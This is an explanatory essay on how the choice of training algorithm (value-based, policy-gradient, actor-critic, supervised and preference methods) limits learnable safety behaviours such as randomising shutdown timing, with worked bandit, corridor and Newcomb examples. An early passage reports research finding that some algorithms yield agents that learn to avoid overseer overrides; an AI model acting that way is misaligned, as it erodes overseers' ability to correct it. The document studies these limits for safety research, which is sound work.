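# How the choice of training algorithm limits which safety behaviours a model can learn

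## The four families of training methods, and where a limit can enter

A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from training, which runs the model on many situations, scores the results or compares them with examples, and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model (its parameters) each time. Developers choose the situations or data, what counts as a good result, and the algorithm that turns results into parameter changes. Most discussion of AI safety concerns the data and the scoring, but the algorithm matters too, because two algorithms given the same situations and scores can produce different behaviour.

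Safety dispositions are stable patterns of behaviour that developers want for safety's sake, such as abstaining when unsure or not resisting shutdown. They are easy to state, but some are hard for particular algorithms to produce, for reasons that have little to do with how capable the model is.

A small textbook task called Cliff Walking shows how this can happen. An agent has to walk from a start to a goal, and the shortest path runs along the edge of a cliff. Each step costs one point, a fall costs a hundred, and now and then the agent takes a random step in order to explore. An algorithm called Q-learning settles on the path along the edge. SARSA, a close relative, settles on a longer path away from it. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, trace the difference to a single assumption. Q-learning computes its estimates as if every later move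 will be the best one available, so the risk of a random stumble never enters them, whereas SARSA averages over the moves the agent really makes. The map and the reward are identical. (If the random steps gradually die out, the difference goes away.)

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, proved something similar for agents whose actions an overseer sometimes overrides. Several standard formulations of the learning goal are equivalent in an ordinary environment but lead to different behaviour when actions can be overridden. Some algorithms produce agents that ignore the overseer entirely, while others produce agents that learn to avoid overrides that would lower their reward.

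The evidence from language models is less clear. *GSPR* (2025) describes a model that judges whether prompts and responses are safe. Its developers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same corpus with three algorithms, and the version that only imitated examples did poorly on material outside the training domains. This result comes from one model and one corpus, and a different set of examples might have closed the gap.

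### States, actions, rewards and policies

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries things and receives a score. At each step the agent is in some state (the situation), takes an action, receives a reward (a number) and moves to a new state. The return is the total reward from a given moment on, with each step of delay shrinking a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

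$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, calculates that with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Discounting therefore favours agents that finish quickly.

A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is a rule that gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, while a stochastic policy gives positive probability to more than one action.

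Often the agent sees less than the full state, which is called partial observation. In the overview's maze example, an image of a door could come from many places, each of which may require a different move. A policy that receives only the image has to treat all those places alike, so the best available policy may be one that picks moves at random.

Text generation fits this scheme, as Yang and colleagues explain. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), chosen from a vocabulary of perhaps 32,000 to 150,000. The reward usually comes once, at the end of the response, and $\gamma$ is commonly 1. The next state is the current text plus the chosen token, so all the randomness comes from the policy. A language model is therefore a stochastic policy even before reinforcement learning.

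### The four basic updates

*Value-based methods* learn action values. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following a given policy. Q-learning, the standard example, updates its estimate after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The update adds the reward just received to the value of the best action in the next state $s'$, then moves the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards that sum. If the estimate starts at 0, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and the action always earns 1 and ends the task, the estimate goes to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271, and gradually approaches 1. The algorithm stores no policy. To act, the agent looks up the value of each action and takes the one with the highest value. DQN does the same with a neural network in place of a table.

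*Policy-gradient methods* skip the values and adjust the action probabilities themselves. The oldest of them, REINFORCE, waits for the return $G_t$ and then changes the parameters $\theta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The last factor, the gradient, is the direction of parameter change that most increases the log-probability of the action just taken. The step in that direction is larger when the return is larger. Usually the model has a score $h$ for each action and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to $e^{h}$. Suppose actions A, B and C each start with probability one third, the agent draws A, the reward is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.3. The score of A rises by 0.2 and the other two fall by 0.1 each. The probability of A rises from 33.3% to 40.3%, and the probabilities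 of B and C both fall to just under 30%.

*Actor-critic methods* add a second learned quantity, the critic $V(s)$, which estimates the return to expect from a state. One simple version of the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\big]\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The bracket is the return minus the critic's prediction. In the earlier example with three actions at probability one third each, if A and B earn 1 and C earns 0, plain REINFORCE learns nothing from drawing C, because it multiplies the step by a return of zero. With a critic that correctly predicts two thirds, the bracket for the same draw is minus two thirds, and the probability of C falls. A2C and PPO belong to this family. PPO also clips its updates so that the policy cannot move too far at once.

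*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) needs no reward. It takes example responses $y$ to prompts $x$ and lowers the cross-entropy loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The loss falls as the model gives more probability to each token of the example, given the prompt and the tokens before it. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains that this loss equals a constant, fixed by the data, plus the KL divergence from the data to the model, which measures how far apart the two probability distributions are. A model with the minimum loss therefore produces responses in the same proportions as its examples.

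Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of responses, one of which a person or another model judged better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a reward model on these pairs and then optimises the original model against it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on the pairs directly. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) notes that DPO in theory recovers the same optimum as RLHF.

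In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a task and a program checks the outcome, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the reference answer or code passes its tests. RLVR normally uses the same policy-gradient or actor-critic updates as other reinforcement learning methods and differs only in the source of the reward.

### What trains today's language models

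Developers train current language models with several of these methods in turn. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the subject, gives the usual order as pretraining, SFT, preference tuning and then reinforcement learning. Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and SFT trains it to answer instead.

Developers vary the recipe. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trains a separate expert for each domain, first with SFT and then with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group average. It then merges the experts by on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes the text and is trained to match the teacher models' probabilities for it. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) uses SFT, then on-policy distillation, then reinforcement learning with rewards from a mixture of reward models, program checks and task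 success. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) uses a variant of GRPO after SFT and takes its rewards only from programs, citing the risk that noise in a learned reward model could swamp the training signal.

In their survey, Yang and colleagues call policy gradients without a critic the practical default for language models. Classical reinforcement learning tends to use critics and action values because pure policy gradients are noisy. With a language model, though, you can sample many responses to the same prompt, and averaging over them removes much of the noise. A critic is also typically another full-sized language model, which doubles the memory needed. Still, PPO, which uses a critic, remains in use, and some evidence suggests that a critic helps with long chains of reasoning.

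Value-based training of language models is rare because a network that outputs token probabilities must be adapted before it can output values. A few methods do exist, such as Q-SFT, which rewrites Q-learning as a modified form of supervised fine-tuning in which the token probabilities encode the action values. The limits of value-based methods therefore apply mainly to agents for games, robots and simulated worlds, while the limits of the other families apply directly to chatbots. Mixing training stages also complicates any diagnosis, because all the stages change the same parameters and a later stage can undo the effects of an earlier one.

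### Four places where a limit can enter

When a trained model lacks a behaviour that its developers wanted, it helps to ask where the behaviour was lost.

The behaviour may have been lost at *expression*, meaning that no setting of the parameters produces it. For example, a policy that always takes the highest-valued action cannot split its choices 70–30 between two actions, however long it is trained.

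A limit can also enter at the *optimum*, when the behaviour is available but the objective does not single it out. Some other policy scores at least as well, so even perfect optimisation need not produce the policy the developers intended.

*Dynamics* concerns the path that updates take during training. Even when the wanted behaviour scores best, training may never reach it, or may reach it and then drift away. Step size, sampling noise and the model's starting point all affect this, though none of them appears in the objective.

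Finally, a limit can come from missing *information*, when a behaviour depends on a fact that the training signal does not contain. Under partial observation, two situations can look the same to the model but call for different actions, and no algorithm can then teach it to tell them apart from what it sees. The same problem arises when the scorer ignores the relevant difference, even if the model can see it.

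### One state, three actions

The smallest useful test is a multi-armed bandit with one state and three actions. The wanted policy takes A and B half the time each and never takes C. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar policy for agents, which would choose at random between earlier and later shutdown while the probability of certain other actions falls to zero.

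Let A and B each earn a reward of 1, and let C earn 0. For supervised training, let half the examples show A and half show B. The table gives the expected reward of four policies and their cross-entropy loss on those examples, in bits.

| Policy (A / B / C) | Expected reward | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 / 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90 / 10 / 0 | 1.00 | 1.74 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 1.00 | infinite |
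| 49 / 49 / 2 | 0.98 | 1.03 |

The first three policies earn the same reward, and always taking A earns more than a near-perfect mixture that takes C one time in fifty. Cross-entropy ranks the even mixture first and the near-perfect mixture a close second.

Q-learning aims to estimate the value of each action, here 1, 1 and 0, and then to take the action with the highest estimate. The limit enters at expression, when the estimates are turned into actions. The agent will pick A every time or B every time, unless the two estimates tie exactly and it breaks ties at random. Random exploration does not fix this. If one step in ten is random, an agent that favours A picks it about 93.3% of the time, and picks B and C about 3.3% of the time each. Using a softmax to turn the values into probabilities does mix A and B, but Thornley and colleagues point out that the probability of every action, including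 C, then never shrinks to zero.

REINFORCE updates a policy to raise its expected reward. The policy can express the even split, since softmax scores can hold A and B at about one half each and push C arbitrarily close to zero. A limit can enter at the optimum or through the dynamics. At the optimum, A and B tie in the table, so the even split earns no more than any other split between them. In the dynamics, sampling noise can shift the policy away from the even split, as in the worked update above, where a single draw of A took probability from B although B earns just as much. Huang and colleagues show that under certain conditions this kind of noise lowers a policy's expected entropy, a measure of how spread out its choices are.

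An actor-critic method pursues the same objective and has the same two weak points. Once C is gone and the critic correctly predicts 1, every draw earns what the critic predicted, so the bracket is zero and learning stops. The policy then stays at whatever split it has reached, whether that is 50–50 or 90–10.

The training signal also lacks information in both cases. A scorer that evaluates one action at a time gives the same score whether the agent chose A by a fair coin flip or by fixed habit. Thornley and colleagues deal with this by lowering the reward for choices the agent has already made often in a series of trials, so that the reward depends on how often the agent makes each choice.

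SFT trains the model to match the examples. Here the model can express the target, and the target is the unique optimum (or very nearly, since a softmax probability never quite reaches zero). A limit can still enter through the information in the examples. Ten demonstrations from people who each toss a fair coin will split five–five only about a quarter of the time, and SFT will learn a six–four split if that is what the examples show. More examples correct this sampling error, but they don't help when the right choice depends on something the demonstrators knew and the model does not.

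### "Cannot" and "is not led to"

Informal writing often confuses two claims: that a method cannot represent a behaviour, and that it can represent the behaviour but does not learn it in training. For example, the claim that reinforcement learning cannot learn to randomise is true of a greedy Q-learner with a fixed set of inputs, except when actions tie. A better reward will not change this, though a new input such as a random number might. The claim is false for REINFORCE, which can represent a random policy and can learn one if the reward favours it. Thornley and colleagues faced both problems. They ruled out value-based methods because standard versions cannot learn stochastic policies, and they designed a special reward because their REINFORCE agents learned to pick the same option nearly every time under an ordinary one.

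The two claims also need different evidence. A few lines of algebra can show what a policy class contains or which policy maximises an objective. Finding out whether the updates reach such a policy mostly takes experiments, though there are theorems for idealised cases. A failed training run alone does not show that the behaviour was impossible to learn.

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), for example, reports three attempts to use DPO to stop a small Brazilian-Portuguese language model from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the model shifted towards the better response and away from the worse on essentially every training pair, but its behaviour when writing freely did not change. As a hypothetical illustration, training might raise the probability of a refusal from one in a million to one in ten thousand and lower that of the harmful answer from 60% to 50%. DPO's training margin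 compares how much each probability has changed relative to the starting model, so the hundredfold increase for the refusal would produce a large margin. The harmful answer would still be about 5,000 times as likely as the refusal. The developers attribute their result to the model's strong initial tendency to comply and a small dataset, and they advise checking what a model writes before trusting its training margin.

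## Why methods that learn action values settle on one choice

As the three-action example showed, a greedy Q-learner makes the same choice nearly every time it is in the same situation. In a large class of problems it loses no reward by doing this, because some policy that never randomises earns as much reward as any policy can.

### When one best action is enough

These problems are finite Markov decision processes (MDPs). They have finitely many states and actions, the agent sees the current state in full, and the reward and the chances of reaching each next state depend only on the current state and action. *The Fundamental Theorem*, a lecture on reinforcement learning theory, proves that in any such process with discounted rewards, an agent can act optimally without memory or randomness by always taking the action with the highest optimal value.

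The proof first shows that using the past can't increase a policy's expected return. Any policy's expected return depends only on how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits given less weight according to the discount factor. A policy that uses only the current state can match these weighted counts by choosing actions in each state in the same proportions as the counts, so it has the same expected return.

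It then gets rid of randomness. Let $v^*(s)$ be the highest expected return that any policy can reach from state $s$. An agent that takes action $a$ and then acts as well as possible can expect

$$q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v^*(s')$$

where $P$ gives the chance of each next state. A policy that randomises earns a weighted average of these values, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. If two actions are worth 5 and 3, taking the first with probability $p$ earns $5p + 3(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 1$. Taking the best action now therefore loses nothing. The same argument applies at the next step and at every step after that, so an agent that always takes the best action reaches $v^*$ from every state.

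The theorem allows for random policies that do equally well. According to the lecture, ties are common. For example, if you add an exact copy of an action, the two tie in every state, and any mixture of them is as good as either alone. But the guarantee covers only reward, so in the earlier example with three actions, an agent that always takes A is optimal even though it lacks the even split its developers wanted.

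The guarantee can also fail when a task adds a limit on average risk, when the agent cannot see the full state, or when the environment responds to the policy itself.

### Situations that look alike

A textbook example called the short corridor shows what happens when the agent cannot see the full state. The corridor is a row of three squares, with the goal just to the right of the third. Each step gives a reward of −1. The agent can go left or right, but the middle square reverses the two moves, and going left in the first square leaves the agent where it is. An agent that could see its position would go right, left, right and finish in three steps. In this example all three squares look the same to the agent, so a policy without memory is defined by one number, the probability $p$ of going right.

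An agent that always goes right shuttles between the first two squares forever, and one that always goes left never leaves the first. If one step in ten is random, these two policies do eventually arrive, after about 44 and 82 steps on average. For any $p$ in between, the expected number of steps is

$$N(p) = \frac{2(2-p)}{p(1-p)}$$

The agent needs the fewest steps on average, 11.66, when $p = 2 - \sqrt{2}$, or about 0.59. If it chooses by flipping a fair coin, it needs only 12.

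A greedy agent cannot learn this policy from action values. At $p = 0.59$, going right and going left have the same average value, about −10.1, if you weight each square by the time the agent spends there. The values show that neither move is better, but they don't give the ratio of 59 to 41.

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, studied the general problem and proposed searching among policies that randomise. Their main example has two states that look identical and two actions. In each state, one action pays $R$ and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action costs $R$ and leaves it in place. The action that pays in one state is the action that costs in the other. With $R = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, the returns are:

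| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Sees the true state and always acts correctly | 10 |
| Alternates between the two actions, starting with the wrong one | 8 |
| Tosses a fair coin at every step | 0 |
| Always takes the same action, starting in the better state | −8 |

Every gap grows in proportion to $R$, so the loss from not randomising has no upper limit. Choosing by coin flip still does much worse than alternating, which requires the agent to remember only its last action. Where developers can add that memory to the agent's inputs, doing so improves performance more than switching to an algorithm that randomises.

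Under partial observation, Q-learning may not find even the best deterministic policy. Singh and colleagues proved that if the agent explores in a fixed way, Q-learning converges to values that depend on how it explored. In the corridor, an agent that explores by tossing a fair coin spends half its time in the first square, a third in the second and a sixth in the third. Going right therefore ends the task one time in six, and going left never does. By their formula, the estimates settle at −6 for right and −7 for left. Once the agent stops exploring, it goes right every time and never reaches the goal.

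In their shutdown work, Thornley and colleagues deliberately use partial observation. Their agents cannot tell one trial from another, so they can vary their choices only by randomising.

### Environments that respond to the policy

A greedy agent can also do badly when it sees everything, if the environment responds to its policy as well as to its actions. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give the example of a self-driving car. A test car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random, and other drivers cannot tell which day it is. Careful driving may well earn more in this test. But once thousands of these cars are on the road and known to drive carefully, other drivers start cutting them off. Careful driving then earns less than it did in the test, because other drivers know it is the cars' policy.

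Bell and colleagues call such a setting a Newcomblike decision process. It is an MDP in which the rewards and the next state may also depend on the agent's action probabilities. Their central concept comes from philosophical decision theory. A policy $\pi$ is *ratifiable* if every action it ever takes has the highest expected return, given that the agent follows $\pi$:

$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; q_\pi(s,a) = \max_{a'} q_\pi(s,a')$$

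Here $q_\pi$ is the true action value when the environment responds to $\pi$. An agent with a ratifiable policy has no reason to change any single action if it treats the environment's response to that policy as fixed.

If a value-based agent settles on a policy, that policy is provably ratifiable, meaning that it takes only actions that are optimal given that the agent follows it. The proof assumes that the agent becomes greedy in the long run and that its value estimates become accurate if its policy settles. If such an agent settled on a policy that sometimes took an inferior action, its estimates would eventually reflect the difference, and greedy choice would then move it away from that policy. The result covers Q-learning and SARSA with a table of values, provided that the agent never stops exploring, uses suitable learning rates, and faces an environment in which small changes of policy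 have small effects.

**Newcomb's problem** shows how much this can cost. There are two boxes. A transparent one contains a small prize, and an opaque one contains a large prize only if a predictor expected the agent to leave the transparent box alone. The agent takes either the opaque box or both. In the version that Bell and colleagues use, the small prize is worth 5, the large one is worth 10, and the predictor fills the opaque box with probability $p$, the agent's own probability of taking one box. The expected rewards are

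$$q(\text{one box}) = 10p, \qquad q(\text{two boxes}) = 10p + 5$$

Taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, whatever the probability $p$ that the agent takes one box. The only ratifiable policy is therefore always to take both. But a policy's average earnings are $5 + 5p$, which rises from 5 for an agent that always takes both to 10 for an agent that always takes one. A value-based agent that mostly takes one box will find, when it explores, that taking both earns more. It switches, the predictor stops filling the opaque box, and the agent's earnings fall by about half. Taking both still looks better by 5, so the agent never switches back.

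This result depends on what the predictor reads. If the predictor guesses the agent's actual choice and is right 90% of the time, taking one box gives an average reward of 9 and taking both gives 6. The problem is then an ordinary MDP, and Q-learning will learn to take one box. An agent that stops exploring can also stay with one box, because it never finds out what reward the alternative gives.

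In **Death in Damascus**, by contrast, the ratifiable policy is also the best one. The agent will die if it is in the same city as Death tomorrow, and Death chooses between Damascus and Aleppo with the same probabilities as the agent. If the agent stays in Damascus with probability $p$ and survival is worth 10, staying is worth $10(1-p)$ and fleeing to Aleppo is worth $10p$. The policy's expected value is $20p(1-p)$, which is 5 for an even split and 0 for either fixed choice. The even split is the only ratifiable policy because the two actions have equal value only there.

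An agent that takes the highest-valued action except on occasional exploratory steps cannot keep choosing Damascus and Aleppo with equal probability, so it never settles. While it favours Damascus, Death goes there too, and the estimated value of Damascus falls until Aleppo looks better. The same then happens in Aleppo. An agent that spent a long period in each city could choose each one half the time overall and still meet Death almost every day, because its choice on any given day was predictable. A test that counted only overall frequencies would not detect that predictability.

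A ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds smoothly, which Bell and colleagues proved with a fixed-point theorem, but it can be very poor. Another of their examples comes closest to a safety designer's problem, because it rewards an agent for keeping its choices nearly even. With $p$ the probability of the first of two actions, the rewards are

$$R_1 = 1 - 100\left(p - \tfrac12\right)^2, \qquad R_2 = -100\left(p - \tfrac12\right)^2$$

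The best policy takes the first action 50.5% of the time and earns about 0.50. But the first action is always worth exactly 1 more than the second, so the only ratifiable policy is to take it every time, which earns −24. Although the policy that maximises reward is almost exactly the wanted mixture, a greedy value-based learner that settles on a policy ends up about as far from that mixture as possible.

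Research on performative reinforcement learning, where deploying a policy changes the environment, makes a similar distinction. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes stable policies, which are optimal when the environment they produce is treated as fixed, from optimal policies, which earn the most when their effect on the environment is included. In one of its examples, always taking action *b* is stable, but taking action *a* 25% of the time can earn more. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that earlier methods, which repeatedly retrain the policy on the current environment, all aim for a stable policy instead of an optimal one.

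An agent can instead evaluate whole policies. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that does this. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decision-making that judges a policy by its worst case when there are no grounds for assigning probabilities. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the prizes are 10 and 1 and the predictor's accuracy can be varied. Taking one box is the better policy whenever the accuracy exceeds 0.55. At 0.9, for example, always taking one box earns 9 on average and always taking both earns 2. The agent chose the best policy at every accuracy, and also in a variant of Death in Damascus where the best policy is a random mixture of actions.

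However, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn in these problems. It calculated what each policy on a list would earn once the predictor had responded, and picked the best. That calculation is enough to explain its success, since any planner that did it would also take one box. Learning from experience to predict each policy's return is harder. Bell and colleagues mention early work on this and say it is not yet clear whether the approach is practical.

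### Sampling from the action values

The obvious repair is to keep the action values and stop being greedy. The agent can sample its action from a softmax over the values:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the agent favours higher values. A very high temperature makes all actions almost equally likely, and a temperature near zero makes the agent greedy. The table applies the formula to the earlier task, where the agent should split its choices evenly between A and B and never take C.

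| Values of A, B, C | Temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 46.8% | 46.8% | 6.3% |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.002% |
| 1, 0.99, 0 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 0.002% |
| 1, 0.99, 0 | 0.001 | 99.995% | 0.005% | almost 0 |
| 1, 0.9, 0 | 0.1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.003% |
| 1, 0.9, 0 | 0.25 | 59.2% | 39.7% | 1.1% |

A low temperature makes C unlikely but also magnifies any small difference between A and B. A high temperature evens out A and B but also makes C more likely. The repair works only if the gap between A and B is far smaller than the gap between them and C.

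Suppose the developers accept any split between A and B up to 60–40 but want C at most once in a million choices. The split requires the gap in value between A and B to be at most 0.41 times the temperature. Suppressing C requires the gap between A and C to be at least 13.3 times the temperature. A temperature can meet both requirements only if the gap between A and C is at least about 33 times the gap between A and B. If A, B and C have values of 1, 0.99 and 0, the ratio is 100, and any temperature from 0.025 to 0.075 works. If B's value is 0.9 instead, the ratio is 10, and no temperature meets both requirements.

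Errors in the estimates affect these gaps, so at a low temperature, two actions with equal true values can get very different probabilities. Small probabilities also add up over long tasks. An agent that takes C with probability 0.002% at each step has about a 2% chance of taking it at least once in a thousand steps.

Changing the reward can help. If C earns −10 instead of 0, the values are 1, 0.9 and −10, and the gap between A and C is 110 times the gap between A and B. At a temperature of 0.5, the model then splits its choices between A and B about 55–45 and picks C less than once in a billion choices.

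Thornley and colleagues point out that softmax never brings a probability to zero. In a footnote they also argue that every action keeps a non-negligible probability, because accurate action values differ by finite amounts. This is too strong as a general claim. An action's probability depends on the gap between values divided by the temperature, and a large enough ratio can push it below one in a billion, which is negligible for most purposes. Their decision to avoid the method is still reasonable, because a designer has to choose the temperature before knowing how far apart the values will be. In a task with many states the gaps also vary, so a temperature that suits one state may be too high in another and too low in a third.

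Softmax can do better when the environment pushes the action values together. Bell and colleagues tested a lopsided Death in Damascus, in which the agent still gets 5 if it meets Death in Aleppo. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to flee to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. Their softmax agents reliably reached this policy if they lowered the temperature slowly enough. When an agent chooses Aleppo too often, the value of Aleppo falls, so the agent chooses it less. As the temperature falls, the two values move closer together and the agent continues to randomise between the cities.

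This correction does not always happen. The same researchers constructed a three-action problem whose only ratifiable policy is an even three-way split. Near that split, a softmax agent tends to learn a less even one, and they proved that if the temperature falls slowly, the agent's policy almost surely never settles. They suspect, based on simulations but without a proof, that the same is true of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the agent's probabilities, if the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning.

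A softmax agent whose temperature stays fixed never becomes greedy, so the theorem about ratifiable policies does not apply to it. In the example that rewards a nearly even split, a temperature of 50 gives exactly the right mixture, but someone has to know to choose 50. No temperature helps much in Newcomb's problem, because taking both boxes is always worth 5 more, so the agent takes one box less than half the time.

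### What soft Q-learning changes

Sampling through a softmax after ordinary Q-learning is inconsistent in the same way as exploring was in Cliff Walking: the values assume greedy choices later on. Soft Q-learning, also called maximum-entropy Q-learning, removes the inconsistency by changing the objective. At each step the agent earns its reward plus a bonus for spreading out its choices, equal to the temperature times the entropy $H$ of its action probabilities:

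$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_t + \tau\, H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\Big]$$

The update replaces the maximum over next actions with a smoothed version:

$$\max_{a'} Q(s',a') \;\;\longrightarrow\;\; \tau \ln \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s',a')/\tau}$$

Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025) explain in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* that, with the entropy bonus, the softmax policy is the exact optimum of the objective. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) extended the method to continuous actions, such as the forces a robot applies. According to *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), the bonus also makes soft Q-learning and policy-gradient methods equivalent. Ordinary Q-learning therefore rules out mixed policies because it takes the greedy maximum, not because it learns action values.

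For the task with actions A, B and C, an entropy bonus solves half the problem. With values of 1, 1 and 0 and a temperature of 0.5, always taking A scores 1.00 and an even split between A and B scores 1.35, so the objective now favours mixing, which the plain reward did not. However, the highest available score is 1.38, for a policy that also takes C 6.3% of the time. The agent can represent a mixture of only A and B, but the objective rewards spreading probability over every action, including the one that the developers want to exclude.

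The bonus also affects what the agent does over time, since a longer episode gives more chances to collect it. The corridor shows this clearly. Sinha and colleagues proved that soft Q-learning converges under partial observation, and they count it as a major advantage that the resulting policy is usually random where that of plain Q-learning is deterministic. If the agent explores with a fair coin and barely discounts the future, their equations give a probability of going right of $1 - e^{-1/\tau}$:

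| Temperature | Probability of going right | Expected steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86% | 19.4 |
| 1 | 63% | 11.8 |
| 1.13 | 59% | 11.7 |
| 2 | 39% | 13.5 |

A temperature of about 1.13 gives the best policy, but the method does not determine that value. At a temperature of 2, the bonus for choosing evenly between left and right is about 1.4 per step, which exceeds the penalty for each step. Since only a move to the right can finish the task, the agent favours moving left to prolong the episode. A designer who wants an agent to be indifferent to when it is shut down would have to correct for this preference for longer episodes.

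Sinha and colleagues also describe a variant that comes closer to the wanted behaviour. It replaces the entropy bonus with a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a chosen reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability and C none, the agent never takes C, whatever C's value. With values of 1, 0.9 and 0 for A, B and C and a temperature of 1, it takes A 52.5% of the time and B 47.5%. A plain softmax can't produce this result at any temperature. However, the designers must already have a policy that behaves as they want and build it into the objective.

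The reference policy also has to stay fixed. Some algorithms penalise each update for moving away from the latest policy, which makes training steadier. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* explains that under such updates the preference for higher-valued actions builds up with each round, until the policy concentrates on the greedy actions.

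## How policy-gradient and actor-critic training represents randomness and loses it

Whether a policy-gradient or actor-critic method can represent a wanted mixture depends on the actor, the part of the model that outputs the policy.

### What each kind of actor can represent

A softmax over discrete actions can represent almost any mixture, as the three-action example showed. To choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, the model has to score A 0.85 higher than B. An action that scores 14 below the highest is chosen less than once in a million times. Language models also choose tokens with a softmax, using one score for each token in the vocabulary.

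Robots and vehicles often need continuous actions, such as a steering angle. DDPG and TD3, two standard actor-critic methods for these tasks, use a deterministic actor, a network that outputs one action for each state. Training shifts that action toward values the critic rates more highly. The agent adds random noise to explore during training, but the noise is not part of the learned policy, so the policy cannot express a mixture of actions, as with greedy Q-learning.

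Other actor-critic methods use a Gaussian actor, which outputs a mean and a standard deviation and draws the action from that bell curve, so the policy has only one peak. Suppose a car has to avoid an obstacle straight ahead. A steering value of −1 is a swerve to the left and +1 a swerve to the right. Values between −0.5 and 0.5 hit the obstacle, and values beyond ±1.5 leave the road. The designers want the car to swerve left and right equally often. A Gaussian can only do this if it is centred on 0, the middle of the obstacle. Safe swerves are then most likely with a standard deviation of about 0.95, at which the car swerves safely 48% of the time, hits the obstacle 40% of the time and leaves the road 12% of the time. A narrow Gaussian centred on −1 is safe almost every time, so training for reward favours picking one side.

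*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem by fitting distributions to a target with two peaks. Depending on the measure of fit, a Gaussian either covers only one peak or spreads over both peaks and the gap between them. A categorical distribution, which has a separate probability for each option, recovers both peaks under either measure. Designers can therefore remove the limit by dividing the steering range into discrete intervals. They can also give the actor a random bit as an extra input, so that even a deterministic actor can go left on 0 and right on 1.

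### Why an even split drifts

A softmax policy that can represent an even split may still not keep it. Take REINFORCE with two actions, A and B, that each earn a reward of 1. Let $p$ be the probability of A, and let $d$ be the score of A minus the score of B. Drawing A raises $d$ by $2\alpha(1-p)$, and drawing B lowers it by $2\alpha p$. The average change is

$$p \cdot 2\alpha(1-p) \;-\; (1-p)\cdot 2\alpha p \;=\; 0$$

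Training therefore favours neither action on average, but it doesn't push the scores back towards equality. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the first draw changes the probability of A from 50% to either 57.4% or 42.6%. If the first draw is A, the second changes that probability to either 63.5% or 48.9%. The difference in scores, $d$, follows a random walk whose typical steps shrink as the policy becomes lopsided. At an even split, every draw moves $d$ by 0.3, but at 99–1, a draw of the common action moves it by only 0.006. A policy that reaches one extreme therefore tends to stay there for a long time, although each draw of the rare action moves it part of the way back.

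Huang and colleagues' theorem that this kind of noise lowers expected entropy applies only when entropy is a concave function of the parameters over the range an update can cover. Random steps in opposite directions then lower entropy on average. With two actions and small steps, the condition holds as long as the likelier action has a probability below about 82%. Noise therefore reliably moves a policy away from an even split, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy will end up always choosing the same action.

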